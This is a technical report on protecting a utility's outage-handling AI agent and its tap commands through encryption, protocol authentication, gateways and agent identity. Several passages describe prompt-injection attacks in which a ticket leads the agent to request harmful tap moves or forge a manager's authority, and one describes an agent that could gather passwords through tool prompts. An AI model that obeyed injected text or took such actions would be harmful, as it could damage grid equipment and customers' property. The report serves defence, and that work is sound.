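David C argues that language models have no boundary between instructions and data to enforce. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received, whether it came from the utility or from a stranger. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, so they should try to reduce its likelihood and limit its effects.

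Two kinds of defence challenge this view. Developers can label outside text as data, or train models to give the owner's instructions priority over that text. David C accepts that both can make attacks harder, but says they impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. Tests by Nasr and colleagues support his caution, because attackers who could adapt got past both defences nearly every time.

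David C's argument from how models work is weaker as a prediction, because models learn many distinctions that nobody programmed into them, and a future design might process instructions and data separately. He allows for this, saying only that there is a "good chance" the problem will remain. But his premise is about what models do reliably now, and even a low failure rate is enough for an attacker who can keep sending tickets. If a future model did become reliable, the improvement would come from the model and not from encryption.

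Source labels are more useful when a fixed program enforces them. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. After reading a customer's ticket, the example agent could do only what the customer could do, which does not include requesting tap moves. The gateway would enforce this limit even if the model ignored the label.

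The gateway is also protected much like a parameterised query. It accepts a feeder number, a direction and a number of steps, so no text in a ticket can rewrite its rules. But the model chooses those values after reading the ticket, so an attacker can influence them through the ticket.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites without protection. David C fears the same could happen with language models. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

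### Whether signed instructions would help

If a valid sender can transmit hostile content, one could also propose that the agent obey only instructions that an authorised manager has signed.

A program outside the model has to verify signatures, because an attacker can type "signed by the control room manager" and the model may accept it. The program can then mark verified instructions as genuine, which stops an attacker from forging a manager's instruction. However, the agent must still read unsigned tickets as data, and the model may follow an instruction in one of them anyway.

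The utility could prevent this by showing the agent only signed content. That might suit an agent that reads only internal maintenance plans, but the example agent would lose most of its purpose, because customers don't sign their outage reports. Even if every sender signed, an attacker with the contractor's laptop could sign the malicious ticket with the contractor's key.

The utility could also require an operator to sign each tap command and have the gateway check the signature. A misled agent could then request a tap change but could not make it without the operator's approval. This is a permission check, and its value depends on whether the operator reads each request before signing.

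Signatures would still help after an attack. An investigator could see which key signed the ticket, revoke that key and look for other tickets from the same source.

### False sensor readings and adversarial inputs

Sensors pose a similar problem. The gateway must use the voltage reading but cannot detect a false one from the number alone, and a genuine sensor can send a false number. If someone has tampered with the sensor, TLS will deliver the wrong voltage unaltered.

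Authenticated encryption detects changes an intruder makes to a sensor reading on the network. TLS does not help if the intruder edits the reading later in the historian database, because its protection ends when the receiver decrypts the record. A signature made in the sensor can be stored with the reading and would reveal that edit. Neither encryption nor a signature detects a measurement that was false at the source.

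A utility can compare one sensor's reading with a second sensor's, so an attacker would have to falsify both readings. This makes false readings easier to catch than hostile text.

Encryption also does not stop adversarial inputs from someone with legitimate access. If that person alters a temperature record in a way the model misjudges, the record still comes from a valid sender and the model still has to process it. Encryption stops only outsiders who try to make such changes in transit. It may also make the attack harder for them to prepare, because they can't collect real records by listening to the network.

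### What encrypted traffic still reveals

TLS hides a message's contents but not its length. If the gateway replies "approved" or "refused", the first reply is one byte longer, so an observer can tell them apart without decrypting anything. The utility can pad every reply to the same length. TLS supports padding but leaves the choice to the application.

Hosted language models reveal more because many stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready. An observer sees a series of packet sizes and pauses that depends partly on the text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this series gives away the topic. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on wordings left out of the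 training data.

McDonald and Bar Or rated each classifier with a score that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags), where 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored over 97% for 17 of the 28 models. They then projected that, if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, 20% of those conversations could be caught for the same 17 models without flagging any others.

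McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that this projection is an extrapolation, and it is less certain than it sounds. Even if they had tested all 11,716 unrelated questions without a false alarm, the rule of three would still allow a false alarm rate of up to about 0.026%. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one, that rate would produce 2.6 false alarms for every 0.2 correct detections, a precision of about 7%. But their classifiers improved with more training data, and a real observer could watch the same user for months.

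All the main results predate the fixes. The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft adopted for its Azure cloud service, adds text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer.

| Defence, tested on GPT-4o mini | Classifier's score before | After |
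|---|---|---|
| Padding of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These reductions look small, partly because the defences helped GPT-4o mini less than most models. Yet Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post about the same research, describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical. Although Microsoft was judging its own service, its conclusion is plausible because a small fall in the score matters a great deal when the topic is rare. Without these defences, the models that scored between 90% and 94% had a projected precision below 3% at 10% recall.

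Padding does not hide timing. One study inferred the topic of conversations on open-source systems with over 90% precision from variations in response speed, according to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. Fake packets partly disguise timing, but they typically doubled or tripled traffic in McDonald and Bar Or's tests.

Agents produce their own traffic patterns. *ANT* (2026) found that bursts of traffic appear near the start of each step an agent takes. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 2,838 multi-agent runs. Their classifier used only encrypted traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task the agents were doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The researchers ran the models on their own server and gave the classifier labelled examples of every task, so they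 did not test the providers' fixes or measure how well an observer would do against an unfamiliar agent.

Someone watching the example utility's internet connection could therefore probably tell when the agent is busy, and perhaps whether it is handling outage tickets or studying sensor history. This is less serious than control of a regulator, but it could help an attacker choose a moment when the staff are overloaded. The utility can reduce the leak by turning off streaming, which Microsoft also suggests to users. It would lose little by doing so, because no person is waiting to see the agent's words appear one by one. An observer would still see the total length of each answer and how long it took.

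The utility can use the same patterns to look for agents that employees installed without permission. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a research method called AgentPrint achieves an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 is perfect, in identifying which agent produced a traffic recording. But this kind of monitoring needs a trained classifier for each agent and does not show which employee is responsible.

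### What encryption does for each class of attack

In the table, encryption includes authenticated connections and digital signatures. Encrypting stored models and data is a separate measure.

| Attack | What encryption does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages in transit | Hides the content | Length, timing and direction |
| Altering a message in transit | Exposes the change, so the receiver rejects the message | Changes made before encryption or after decryption |
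| Resending an old command | Rejects the copy | Early data |
| Blocking or delaying messages | Nothing | Lost commands, and old commands that arrive late |
| Using a stolen key | Nothing once the thief has the key | Anything the key's owner may do |
| Prompt injection | Stops an outsider from inserting text in transit | Hostile text from any valid sender |
| Poisoned tools or memory | Exposes changes in transit or after signing | A malicious tool description, or a false note that the agent saved itself |
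| Poisoned training data | Shows whether anyone changed the data after signing | Bad examples already in the data |
| False sensor readings | Exposes changes after the reading leaves the sensor | A faulty sensor or one that someone has tampered with |
| Adversarial inputs | Stops an outsider from altering data in transit | Crafted data from a valid source |
| Compromised supplier | Shows that an update carries the supplier's signature | A malicious update signed with the supplier's real key |
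| The agent's own errors or a badly chosen goal | Nothing | Harmful requests from a genuine agent |

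## Encryption standards for control networks

TLS can protect the example agent's tap commands only if the voltage regulators support it, and much industrial equipment does not. Several standards add authentication or encryption to the protocols this equipment uses, but many operators leave these protections off, sometimes for good reasons.

### Why many controllers accept any command

Modbus, one of the most common industrial protocols, dates from 1979 and originally ran over a serial cable between a controller and nearby devices. A serial Modbus command contains the receiving device's address, a code for the action, the data and a checksum. The checksum catches errors caused by electrical noise, but anyone who alters the command can calculate a new checksum, and nothing in the command proves who sent it.

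This was reasonable when an intruder had to enter the building and attach a device to the cable. DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water, has a similar history. NIST describes it as designed for utilities' private, isolated networks, first over serial lines and, from 1998, also over Ethernet. Utilities later connected many of these networks to offices, suppliers and rented telecom lines but kept the same protocols.

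Most OT networks still operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance that CISA wrote with four other US departments and agencies. ("Zero trust" means checking every request instead of trusting everything inside the network.)

At the example utility, an intruder on the field network could send tap commands straight to a regulator, bypassing the policy gateway and its step limit. The gateway's limits protect a feeder only if the regulators reject commands from any other source.

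### Modbus inside TLS

The Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) specifies how to send ordinary Modbus messages over a TLS connection without changing them. Both ends must present certificates, and the device must end the connection if the client does not send one.

The client's certificate can also contain a role, such as "Operator". The device checks whether that role permits each request and returns an error if it doesn't. The example utility could give the gateway a role that permits tap moves and its monitoring software a read-only role. But the role check is only recommended, and each manufacturer designs its own rules, so the utility has to ask for the check when it buys regulators. It also still needs the gateway to count steps.

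Encryption is optional in this standard, and devices should be able to use a TLS setting that authenticates each message without encrypting it. TLS 1.3 originally had no such setting. RFC 9150 later added one, without the endorsement of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS. Industry is still interested in RFC 9150, which Europe's Rail (2026) lists among the references for its specification of secure railway components.

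TLS does not fit old serial lines, which many field devices still use. IETF's *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* (2025) proposes separate protection for them, but it is a draft, not a standard. Newer equipment is easier to protect. SunSpec, an industry group for solar and storage equipment, has a secure version of its own Modbus interface that uses certificates and roles, which would help on feeders with a lot of rooftop solar.

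### DNP3 Secure Authentication

EPRI described DNP3 in 2014 as the most widely used utility communications protocol in North America. Its security extension, DNP3 Secure Authentication, first appeared in 2007. Version 5 combines a challenge with a message authentication code (MAC), as *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) explains. For a tap command, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The gateway sends "lower one step".
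2. The regulator's controller replies with a challenge that contains a random number.
3. The gateway calculates a MAC from the challenge and the command, using a key that both sides share.
4. The controller repeats the calculation and moves the tap only if the two codes match.

An intruder who replays an earlier exchange will fail because the controller sends a new random number each time. A faster mode attaches the MAC to the command to avoid the extra round trip, but neither mode encrypts the messages.

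The extension authenticates "critical" messages, such as control commands, and lets a utility upgrade gradually by mixing devices that support it with devices that do not. However, it may leave voltage reports unprotected. An intruder who cannot forge a tap command could then falsify a voltage report and cause the gateway to send the wrong command. The example utility should treat voltage reports as critical too.

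Secure Authentication also cannot prove which person is behind a command. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019) explains that earlier versions gave each user a separate key, but the master station (the computer that sends the commands) had to know all the keys and could impersonate any user. The committee responsible for DNP3 therefore decided to drop the feature. At the example utility, a regulator can confirm that a command came from the gateway, but only the gateway can record whether the agent, an operator or an intruder asked for it.

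The DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* lists a new DNP3 Security Layer and an Authorization Management Protocol among the group's current work. A utility buying regulators now should ask whether the manufacturer will add support for both through an update.

Another option is to send ordinary DNP3 through TLS or IPsec, which encrypts all traffic between two points on a network. *All About Eve* (Rosborough, Gordon and Waldron, 2019) compares both with Secure Authentication. Either tunnel protects readings as well as commands, but it often ends at a separate box beside the controller, so the last stretch of cable is unprotected.

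### OPC UA and IEC 62351

OPC UA is a newer protocol that connects controllers to historians, operators' screens and other software. Its three security modes are "None", "Sign" and "SignAndEncrypt". In the last two, the two ends first identify themselves with certificates and agree on keys. "Sign" mode then attaches a MAC to every message but leaves the contents readable. An administrator should disable "None" on the server, because otherwise a client may be able to choose it.

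Industrial documents often call adding a message authentication code (MAC) "signing", even though a MAC is not a digital signature. In this usage, "signing" means only that the receiver can check where a message came from and whether anyone changed it.

IEC 62351 is a family of standards for securing the protocols that power companies use. According to IEC, these include DNP3 and the IEC 61850 protocols used in substations, and the series also covers roles and key management. One part specifies how to use TLS, which suits most traffic between a control centre and a substation but not the fastest messages inside the substation.

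### The three-millisecond limit

When a protective relay detects a short circuit, it sends a message to open a circuit breaker. IEC 61850 allows at most 3 milliseconds end to end for some of these messages. The relay sends them directly over Ethernet to several devices at once, so TLS, which connects exactly two programs, cannot protect them.

Suppose a message has a limit of 3 milliseconds, and the network and the devices' ordinary work take 2, leaving 1 for security. If a small processor takes 2 milliseconds to make a digital signature and the receiver takes 1 to check it, the total is 5 milliseconds, and the message is too late. With a message authentication code (MAC) that takes 0.05 milliseconds at each end, the total is 2.1 milliseconds. These timings are assumptions, and a faster processor would help, but MACs are almost always much faster than signatures.

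Measurements are even harder to sign. In a common configuration, a device reports current and voltage 80 times per cycle, or 4,800 times a second on a 60-hertz grid, which leaves about 0.2 milliseconds for each report. A processor that needed 2 milliseconds per signature could sign only 500 reports a second.

The 2007 edition of IEC 62351-6, the part that covers these messages, specified digital signatures, but the 2020 edition uses message authentication codes (MACs), trading some security for speed. *EN IEC 62351-6:2020* (iTeh Standards, 2020) lists message authentication and replay protection among its methods. All the devices in a group share a key, so an intruder who takes over one relay could forge messages from the others.

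Tap commands are still worth protecting. The example regulator takes four seconds to move one step, so even a slow signature would barely delay it.

### Clauses that require cryptography

The main rules rarely require utilities to encrypt control traffic. CIP-012, the grid standard on communications between control centres, requires utilities to have a plan to reduce the risk that someone reads or alters real-time monitoring data in transit. The plan must identify the protection used, where the utility applies it, and who is responsible when different companies own the two control centres. Utilities usually use encryption, but the standard does not require it. The current version, CIP-012-2, also requires utilities to plan for the loss of these links.

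CIP-012 does not cover links from a control centre to field equipment, so it would not apply to the example gateway's commands even if the feeders were part of the bulk electric system. CIP-005 requires encryption more directly, but for remote access by engineers, who must encrypt their connections to certain medium- and high-impact systems as far as an intermediate computer.

IEC 62443 fits the example better. Part 3-3 requires a control system to be able to protect the integrity of its communications (SR 3.1), and to be able to do so with cryptography from security level 3. SR 4.1 covers confidentiality, and SR 4.3 requires any cryptography to follow accepted industry practice. The example utility chose level 3 for integrity and level 1 for confidentiality in its field zone. Authenticating tap commands without encrypting them would fit that choice well.

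In the EU, Article 21(2)(h) of NIS2 requires policies and procedures on the use of cryptography and, "where appropriate", encryption. The directive does not specify an algorithm or a protocol. A utility could decide not to encrypt a particular control link, but it should record why, because a regulator may ask. Article 21 also requires utilities to take account of the state of the art, which makes it harder to justify leaving a new system unprotected than an old one.

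### Validated cryptography and FIPS 140-3

Even a sound algorithm can fail if a product uses it badly, for example by generating keys that an attacker can guess. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for checking cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that performs the encryption and handles the keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a programme that NIST runs with Canada's cyber security agency then issues a certificate. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones add protection against physical tampering.

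US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information with cryptography. NIST treats unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection. The rule applies to federal power agencies such as the Bonneville Power Administration, but to other utilities only if a contract requires it.

Suppliers are sometimes unclear about what they have had validated. Under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, NIST stated that using an approved algorithm does not by itself make a product compliant. A buyer should ask for the module's certificate number and check that the product contains the validated version and runs it in the approved mode.

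NIST is phasing out FIPS 140-2. According to Encryption Consulting, NIST approved its successor in March 2019 and had stopped accepting new modules under the old standard by April 2022. Under NIST's timetable, agencies can use modules with active FIPS 140-2 certificates in new systems until 21 September 2026, after which the certificates move to a "Historical List".

A module's certificate can become historical even if no one has broken the module. AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration* notes that existing equipment does not automatically become unusable. An agency can keep using it after assessing the risk. For the example utility, a regulator with a FIPS 140-2 module can stay in service, but new contracts should specify FIPS 140-3.

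Validation can also conflict with security updates. If a supplier fixes a flaw in the module, the corrected version may need a new certificate, which can take months. Until then, an agency has to choose between running the corrected version uncertified and keeping the certified one with its known flaw. The corrected version is usually safer for equipment that an attacker can reach.

### Why operators leave the protections off

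On 10 February 2026, CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, an interview study of operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food. CISA wanted to know why so few operators use secure versions of common industrial protocols, which have existed for over 20 years.

Cost was a main reason secure protocols were slow to catch on in control networks. Operators reported that upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the component itself, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026). Some also had to pay for licences, faster hardware and training. Separating and monitoring networks seemed more predictable and easier to justify.

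Most of the operators also found it hard to issue and renew certificates and needed outside help. Field engineers manage the devices and security staff manage the certificates, so sometimes neither group takes full responsibility for renewals. Operators feared that an expired certificate could cause a device to drop a critical safety message.

Interviews are good at revealing reasons like these but cannot show how common each one is. Some operators may also have cited cost to explain a decision they never really made. CISA's April guidance gives a simpler explanation for some modern equipment. The secure features are present but often disabled, to make devices easier to connect or keep them compatible with older ones.

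### Whether to encrypt everything

Control engineers have a serious argument against encrypting all OT traffic. Many utilities detect intruders by reading copies of the messages on the control network. If someone commands a regulator to move up 12 steps, a monitoring program can detect the commands and raise an alarm. Once the messages are encrypted, the program can read only their size and timing unless the utility gives it the keys, which an attacker could then steal.

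Old devices are another obstacle. In Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), Richard Groome, an OT specialist at the security company e2e-assure, argues that hardware limits, suppliers' restrictions or safety certification can rule out adding encryption to existing equipment. These constraints are real. Where the protocol cannot change, he recommends better monitoring, which his company sells.

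Recent attacks also suggest that default passwords are a more urgent problem for many operators than unencrypted protocols such as Modbus, because encryption does little to stop an attacker who can log in with a default password. In late 2025, attackers took over control devices at Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The targeted systems used default usernames and passwords, according to ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack*. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of US water systems in at least 12 states, in which many of the affected devices were exposed to the internet with default passwords or none.

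Operators can authenticate a command without encrypting it. Help Net Security reports that CISA recommends signing OT messages broadly and encrypting only those with sensitive contents, such as passwords and key exchanges. Signing prevents an intruder from forging a command but leaves it readable to monitoring programs. Many operators in CISA's study had assumed that secure communication means encrypting everything.

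Signing messages without encrypting them answers the objection about monitoring, but the argument for it is less convincing on certificates. CISA argues that signatures are generally safer than full encryption because an expired certificate will not stop operations if the messages remain readable. That is true only if the device accepts a message whose signature it can no longer fully verify. If the gateway's certificate expires at midnight and the regulator enforces the date, the next connection will fail whether or not the messages are encrypted.

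A utility has to choose what each device does when a certificate expires. The example regulator can safely refuse commands, because its automatic controller will keep the voltage within the band until someone renews the certificate. A breaker that ignores a trip message could let a fault destroy a transformer, so it may be better for the breaker to accept the message and raise an alarm. Some operators in CISA's study considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later. That is sensible for a short period, but temporary exceptions in control systems tend to last.

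If a device cannot check signatures, CISA suggests putting a separate encryption box in front of it. At the example utility, the unprotected cable between the box and the regulator could be a metre long and inside a locked cabinet.

Encryption is still worthwhile on some links. CISA wants operators to require it for traffic into and out of the control network, especially over other companies' lines. Dragos, an industrial security company, notes that control traffic often crosses a third-party network that the utility cannot trust. CISA also suggests that operators who encrypt selectively should encrypt the parts of a message that reveal its purpose, such as register addresses, before routine readings.

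AI attackers may strengthen the case for encrypting sensor readings, because agents in PLCBench caused lasting harm more often when they could see more readings. An intruder who secretly records a feeder's voltage for a month could give an agent similar help. One experiment does not justify encrypting every sensor's readings, but it weakens the argument that voltage readings are too harmless to encrypt.

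For the example utility, authenticating every command and voltage report should come first. It can then encrypt the links that leave its own property.

### Quantum computers and equipment that lasts decades

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key algorithms that protect most communication today. No publicly known machine is close to that size, but a regulator the utility installs in 2026 may still be working in 2050. Post-quantum cryptography uses algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

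MACs and encryption with long shared keys should remain safe against quantum computers. But CISA's *Post Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) warns that secure communication often depends on public-key cryptography even when a shared key protects the data, because the two ends use public keys to agree on or deliver the shared key. A quantum computer could therefore break a TLS connection that sets up its keys with conventional public-key methods, while DNP3 Secure Authentication with manually installed keys would remain largely secure.

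NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

| Standard | Algorithm | Use | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 203 | ML-KEM | Agreeing a shared key | 1,184 bytes one way and 1,088 back, for ML-KEM-768 |
| FIPS 204 | ML-DSA | Digital signatures | 2,420 bytes, for the smallest version |
| FIPS 205 | SLH-DSA | Digital signatures that rely on a different kind of mathematics | 7,856 bytes, for the smallest version |

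Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when they have a quantum computer. By then, a tap command from 2026 will be worthless, but a network diagram might still be useful. The example utility should therefore start with the links that carry diagrams, contracts and customers' details over the internet.

Signatures are a different problem, because nobody can go back and forge a command that a regulator carried out years ago. The risk begins if equipment still trusts the old signatures once a quantum computer can forge them. Firmware, the software built into a device, is the most worrying case. If a regulator can only check today's signatures and the checking code is in permanent memory, an attacker in 2045 could forge an update, and the utility would have to replace the hardware.

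Governments have set target dates for the change.

| Issuer | First target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| US: NIST, draft of November 2024 | Discourage RSA-2048 and algorithms of similar strength after 2030 | Disallow all vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2035 |
| UK: NCSC, March 2025 | Find what needs to change by 2028, complete the most urgent changes by 2031 | Complete the migration by 2035 |
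| EU: coordinated roadmap, June 2025 | Start by the end of 2026, complete high-risk uses by the end of 2030 | Complete as many medium-risk uses as feasible by the end of 2035 |

None of these documents directly binds the example utility. The dates could move earlier if quantum computers improve quickly, so a utility should check for newer versions before copying a date into a contract. Even the latest target date falls well within the working life of equipment on sale today.

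### When a signature is too big for the line

An Ethernet frame normally carries up to 1,500 bytes of data. An ML-DSA-44 signature, the smallest version in FIPS 204, is 2,420 bytes, so the signature alone needs at least two frames. Ordinary network software can split and reassemble data, but the fast messages between protective relays have to fit in a single frame, so they could not carry this signature even if the processors were quick enough.

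Slow serial lines have a worse problem. A 9,600-baud line usually sends ten bits for each byte, which makes 960 bytes a second.

| What the sender adds to a command | Size | Time at 9,600 baud |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-byte MAC | 16 bytes | 0.02 seconds |
| An ECDSA signature, common today | 64 bytes | 0.07 seconds |
| An ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 bytes | 2.5 seconds |
| The smallest SLH-DSA signature | 7,856 bytes | 8.2 seconds |

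A 2.5-second delay is tolerable for one regulator that takes four seconds to move. But if 20 regulators share the line, sending one signed command to each would occupy it for 50 seconds and delay voltage reports.

The utility can avoid most of this by using public-key cryptography only to start a connection and MACs for the commands that follow, as TLS does. Starting a connection is then the slow part. If each end sends one certificate, the signatures, public keys and key exchange total about 14,600 bytes with ML-DSA-44 and ML-KEM-768, which takes 15 seconds at 9,600 baud. Today's common algorithms need about 450 bytes, or half a second. A regulator that keeps its connection open rarely has this delay, but one whose radio link drops every few minutes would have it at each reconnection unless it can resume an earlier session without repeating the full exchange.

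The large signatures are less of a problem for firmware, because a 2-megabyte update already takes about 35 minutes on the same line and an SLH-DSA signature adds only 8 seconds.

Few utilities will replace working regulators just to change an algorithm. CISA urges manufacturers to support "crypto-agility", the ability to switch algorithms through an update. The example utility would therefore need to ask manufacturers for spare memory and processing power and a promise of updates, because a controller that can barely handle today's signatures may not be able to handle the new ones. A separate encryption box is also easier to replace every eight years or so than a regulator that lasts 30 years.

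### The links the example agent adds

The agent adds several links to the utility's networks and makes the voltage reports more important, because the gateway relies on them.

| Link | Main concern | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system and mailbox to the agent | Customers' details, altered text | TLS with encryption |
| Historian copy to the agent | Altered readings | OPC UA in "SignAndEncrypt" mode or TLS, with data flowing only towards the office |
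| Agent to the hosted language model | Disclosure over the internet | TLS 1.3 with post-quantum key agreement where the provider offers it |
| Agent to the work-order system | False or altered orders | TLS with certificates at both ends |
| Agent to the gateway | Forged or altered tap requests | TLS with certificates at both ends and encryption, because the link crosses into the control network |
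| Gateway to the regulators | Forged, replayed or delayed commands | DNP3 Secure Authentication or Modbus over TLS, plus an expiry time, with encryption on any line the utility does not own |
| Voltage sensors to the gateway | Altered or old readings | The same authentication as for commands, plus the time of each reading |

If the utility can afford to upgrade only one of these links at first, it should upgrade the link from the gateway to the regulators. An intruder who can forge commands on that link bypasses the gateway's limits and can move a tap as often as the regulator allows, while a forged request from the agent must still pass those limits. The utility should protect the voltage reports next, since a false reading can lead to a tap change that is permitted but harmful.

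## Agent identity, signed commands and permission checks

A voltage regulator whose links use authentication accepts commands only from the gateway, but the gateway still has to filter the agent's requests. A deceived agent still passes every check of its keys and certificates, so the gateway also needs rules that limit what any agent may do.

### One tap request from start to finish

A customer reports dim lights on feeder 12. The agent reads the ticket, finds the feeder at 0.96 of its nominal voltage and decides to request a two-step voltage increase.

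1. An identity service has already checked which program is running on the agent's server and given it a certificate that expires after an hour. No other agent has the matching private key.
2. The agent and the gateway open a mutual TLS connection, so each has checked the other's certificate.
3. The agent obtains a token, a signed digital pass that lasts five minutes. The token names the shift supervisor as the person responsible and the agent as the program acting for her. Only the gateway may accept it.
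4. The agent sends a command that contains the feeder, the direction, the number of steps, a unique number, the time and an expiry 30 seconds later. It signs all of this with its private key.
5. The gateway checks the token and the signature, and rejects the command if it has expired or its number has appeared before. It then applies its fixed rules. Nobody has moved this tap in the last 15 minutes, the voltage reading is new, and two steps would bring the feeder to 0.9725, inside the permitted band.
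6. The gateway sends its own authenticated command to the regulator.
7. A separate program logs the signed command, the names in the token, the ticket, the voltage reading, the gateway's decision and the result.

The software around the language model holds the private key and signs requests with it. The model has no access to the key, so a malicious ticket cannot make the model reveal it. But the software signs any request the model produces, including one that results from a malicious ticket.

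Each log entry also contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 500, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so the logging program should copy the latest one to a separate system every few minutes.

### Credentials that expire

Many organisations give agents much weaker credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, describes people who give an agent their own password. The log then shows that the employee's account opened a file, but not whether the employee or the agent was using it. Some developers give the agent a permanent key for each service, often stored unprotected in a settings file. Anyone who copies the key can use it. If the example utility replaced its keys once a year, a key stolen on a random day would work for another six months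 on average, compared with at most five minutes for the token.

If the gateway accepts a token from anyone, a thief can use even a short-lived one before it expires. NIST therefore also recommends tokens that work only for a sender who can prove they hold a particular private key. The example gateway could accept the token only over a connection that uses the agent's own certificate.

The utility can build all this from existing standards. For the agent's identity, it can use the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which gives each running program a name within an organisation, such as "outage agent" at the utility, and a short-lived document that proves the name. The document can be a certificate, which suits mutual TLS, or a signed token. Software that implements SPIFFE renews the document automatically, so nobody has to install a permanent secret on the server.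 SPIFFE establishes which program is calling, but other systems must control what that program may do.

OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, covers the delegation. In its token exchange extension, RFC 8693, the agent sends an authorisation server one token representing the supervisor and another representing itself. The server returns a new token with the supervisor as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor". The extension also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the supervisor. The utility should switch off impersonation because it would prevent the gateway from telling her requests from the agent's.

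Longer delegation chains are harder to control. If the agent passes the task to a second agent, the new token can list both, but under RFC 8693, the receiver must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. Listing both agents does not make the second agent's powers narrower than the first's. According to NIST, a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to help narrow authority each time one program delegates to another.

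The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to their tools, has authorisation rules based on OAuth. The November 2025 version requires a tool's server to check that each token was issued for that server, and forbids it from forwarding the token to another service. At the utility, a compromised ticket tool could therefore not reuse its token at the gateway. However, authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules cover connections over HTTP but not tools that run as local programs on the agent's machine. The rules also only control access to a tool, so MCP alone would not stop an authorised agent from asking for 12 steps.

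MCP also lets software ask a person for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use this to collect someone's password and then impersonate them. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but a tired operator might still enter a password.

### Whether mutual TLS can prove who sent a command

The guidance on agents from ASD's ACSC and its partners includes much of the same cryptographic advice. Each agent should be a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of agents and their roles, regularly compare it with the running agents, and refuse any key that is not in the registry. At the utility, these checks would catch a test copy of the agent that someone forgot to switch off.

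The agencies also want a new authorization decision for each action. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on approvals it received at startup, and an attacker who has compromised its scheduling tool uses them to reach account-management functions. Agents should have no write access to logs and should not change their own privileges. If an agent delegates work, the delegation should have an expiry time and leave a record.

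Mutual TLS shows the gateway who is calling, but it does not provide non-repudiation, which would prevent a sender from credibly denying that it sent a message. The agencies therefore overstate its protection when they recommend it for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation". Both ends share the keys that protect each record, so either could have made it, and the agent's handshake signature does not cover the requests that follow.

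Suppose a supplier runs the agent as a cloud service, and the utility blames the agent for a tap move that damaged customers' appliances. The utility produces a recording of the encrypted traffic and the keys to decrypt it. The supplier can reply that the utility could have used the same keys to forge the recording. A signed command would settle whether the command came from the agent, because only the supplier has the agent's private key.

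A signature proves less if the utility runs both the agent and the gateway, because an insurer or regulator could object that the utility also controlled the agent's key. Storing the key in hardware that never releases it helps prevent theft, but the server's owner could still use the hardware to sign something. Sending each log fingerprint to an outside company as it is made would provide better evidence, since the utility could not rewrite the record after an accident.

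The agencies may have used "non-repudiation" loosely to mean a record of which agent called which service. Mutual TLS and a well-protected log are enough for that. A utility that expects to need proof in a dispute should ask for signed commands in its contract.

### NIST's ten tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth (2026) with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, set out ten principles on 27 October 2026. The principles grew out of a February concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets' combined requirements. The table applies that summary to the example utility.

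| What the tenets require | At the utility |
|---|---|
| An agent has its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for | The agent has its own key and never uses the supervisor's login |
| Someone can trace the agent to whoever launched it | The registry names the engineer who started it |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The token lasts five minutes and works only at the gateway |
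| People take part when the stakes rise | An operator approves unusual moves |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The gateway applies rules that the model cannot change |
| The agent cannot alter the record of its actions, and tampering is evident | A separate program keeps the log and its fingerprints |

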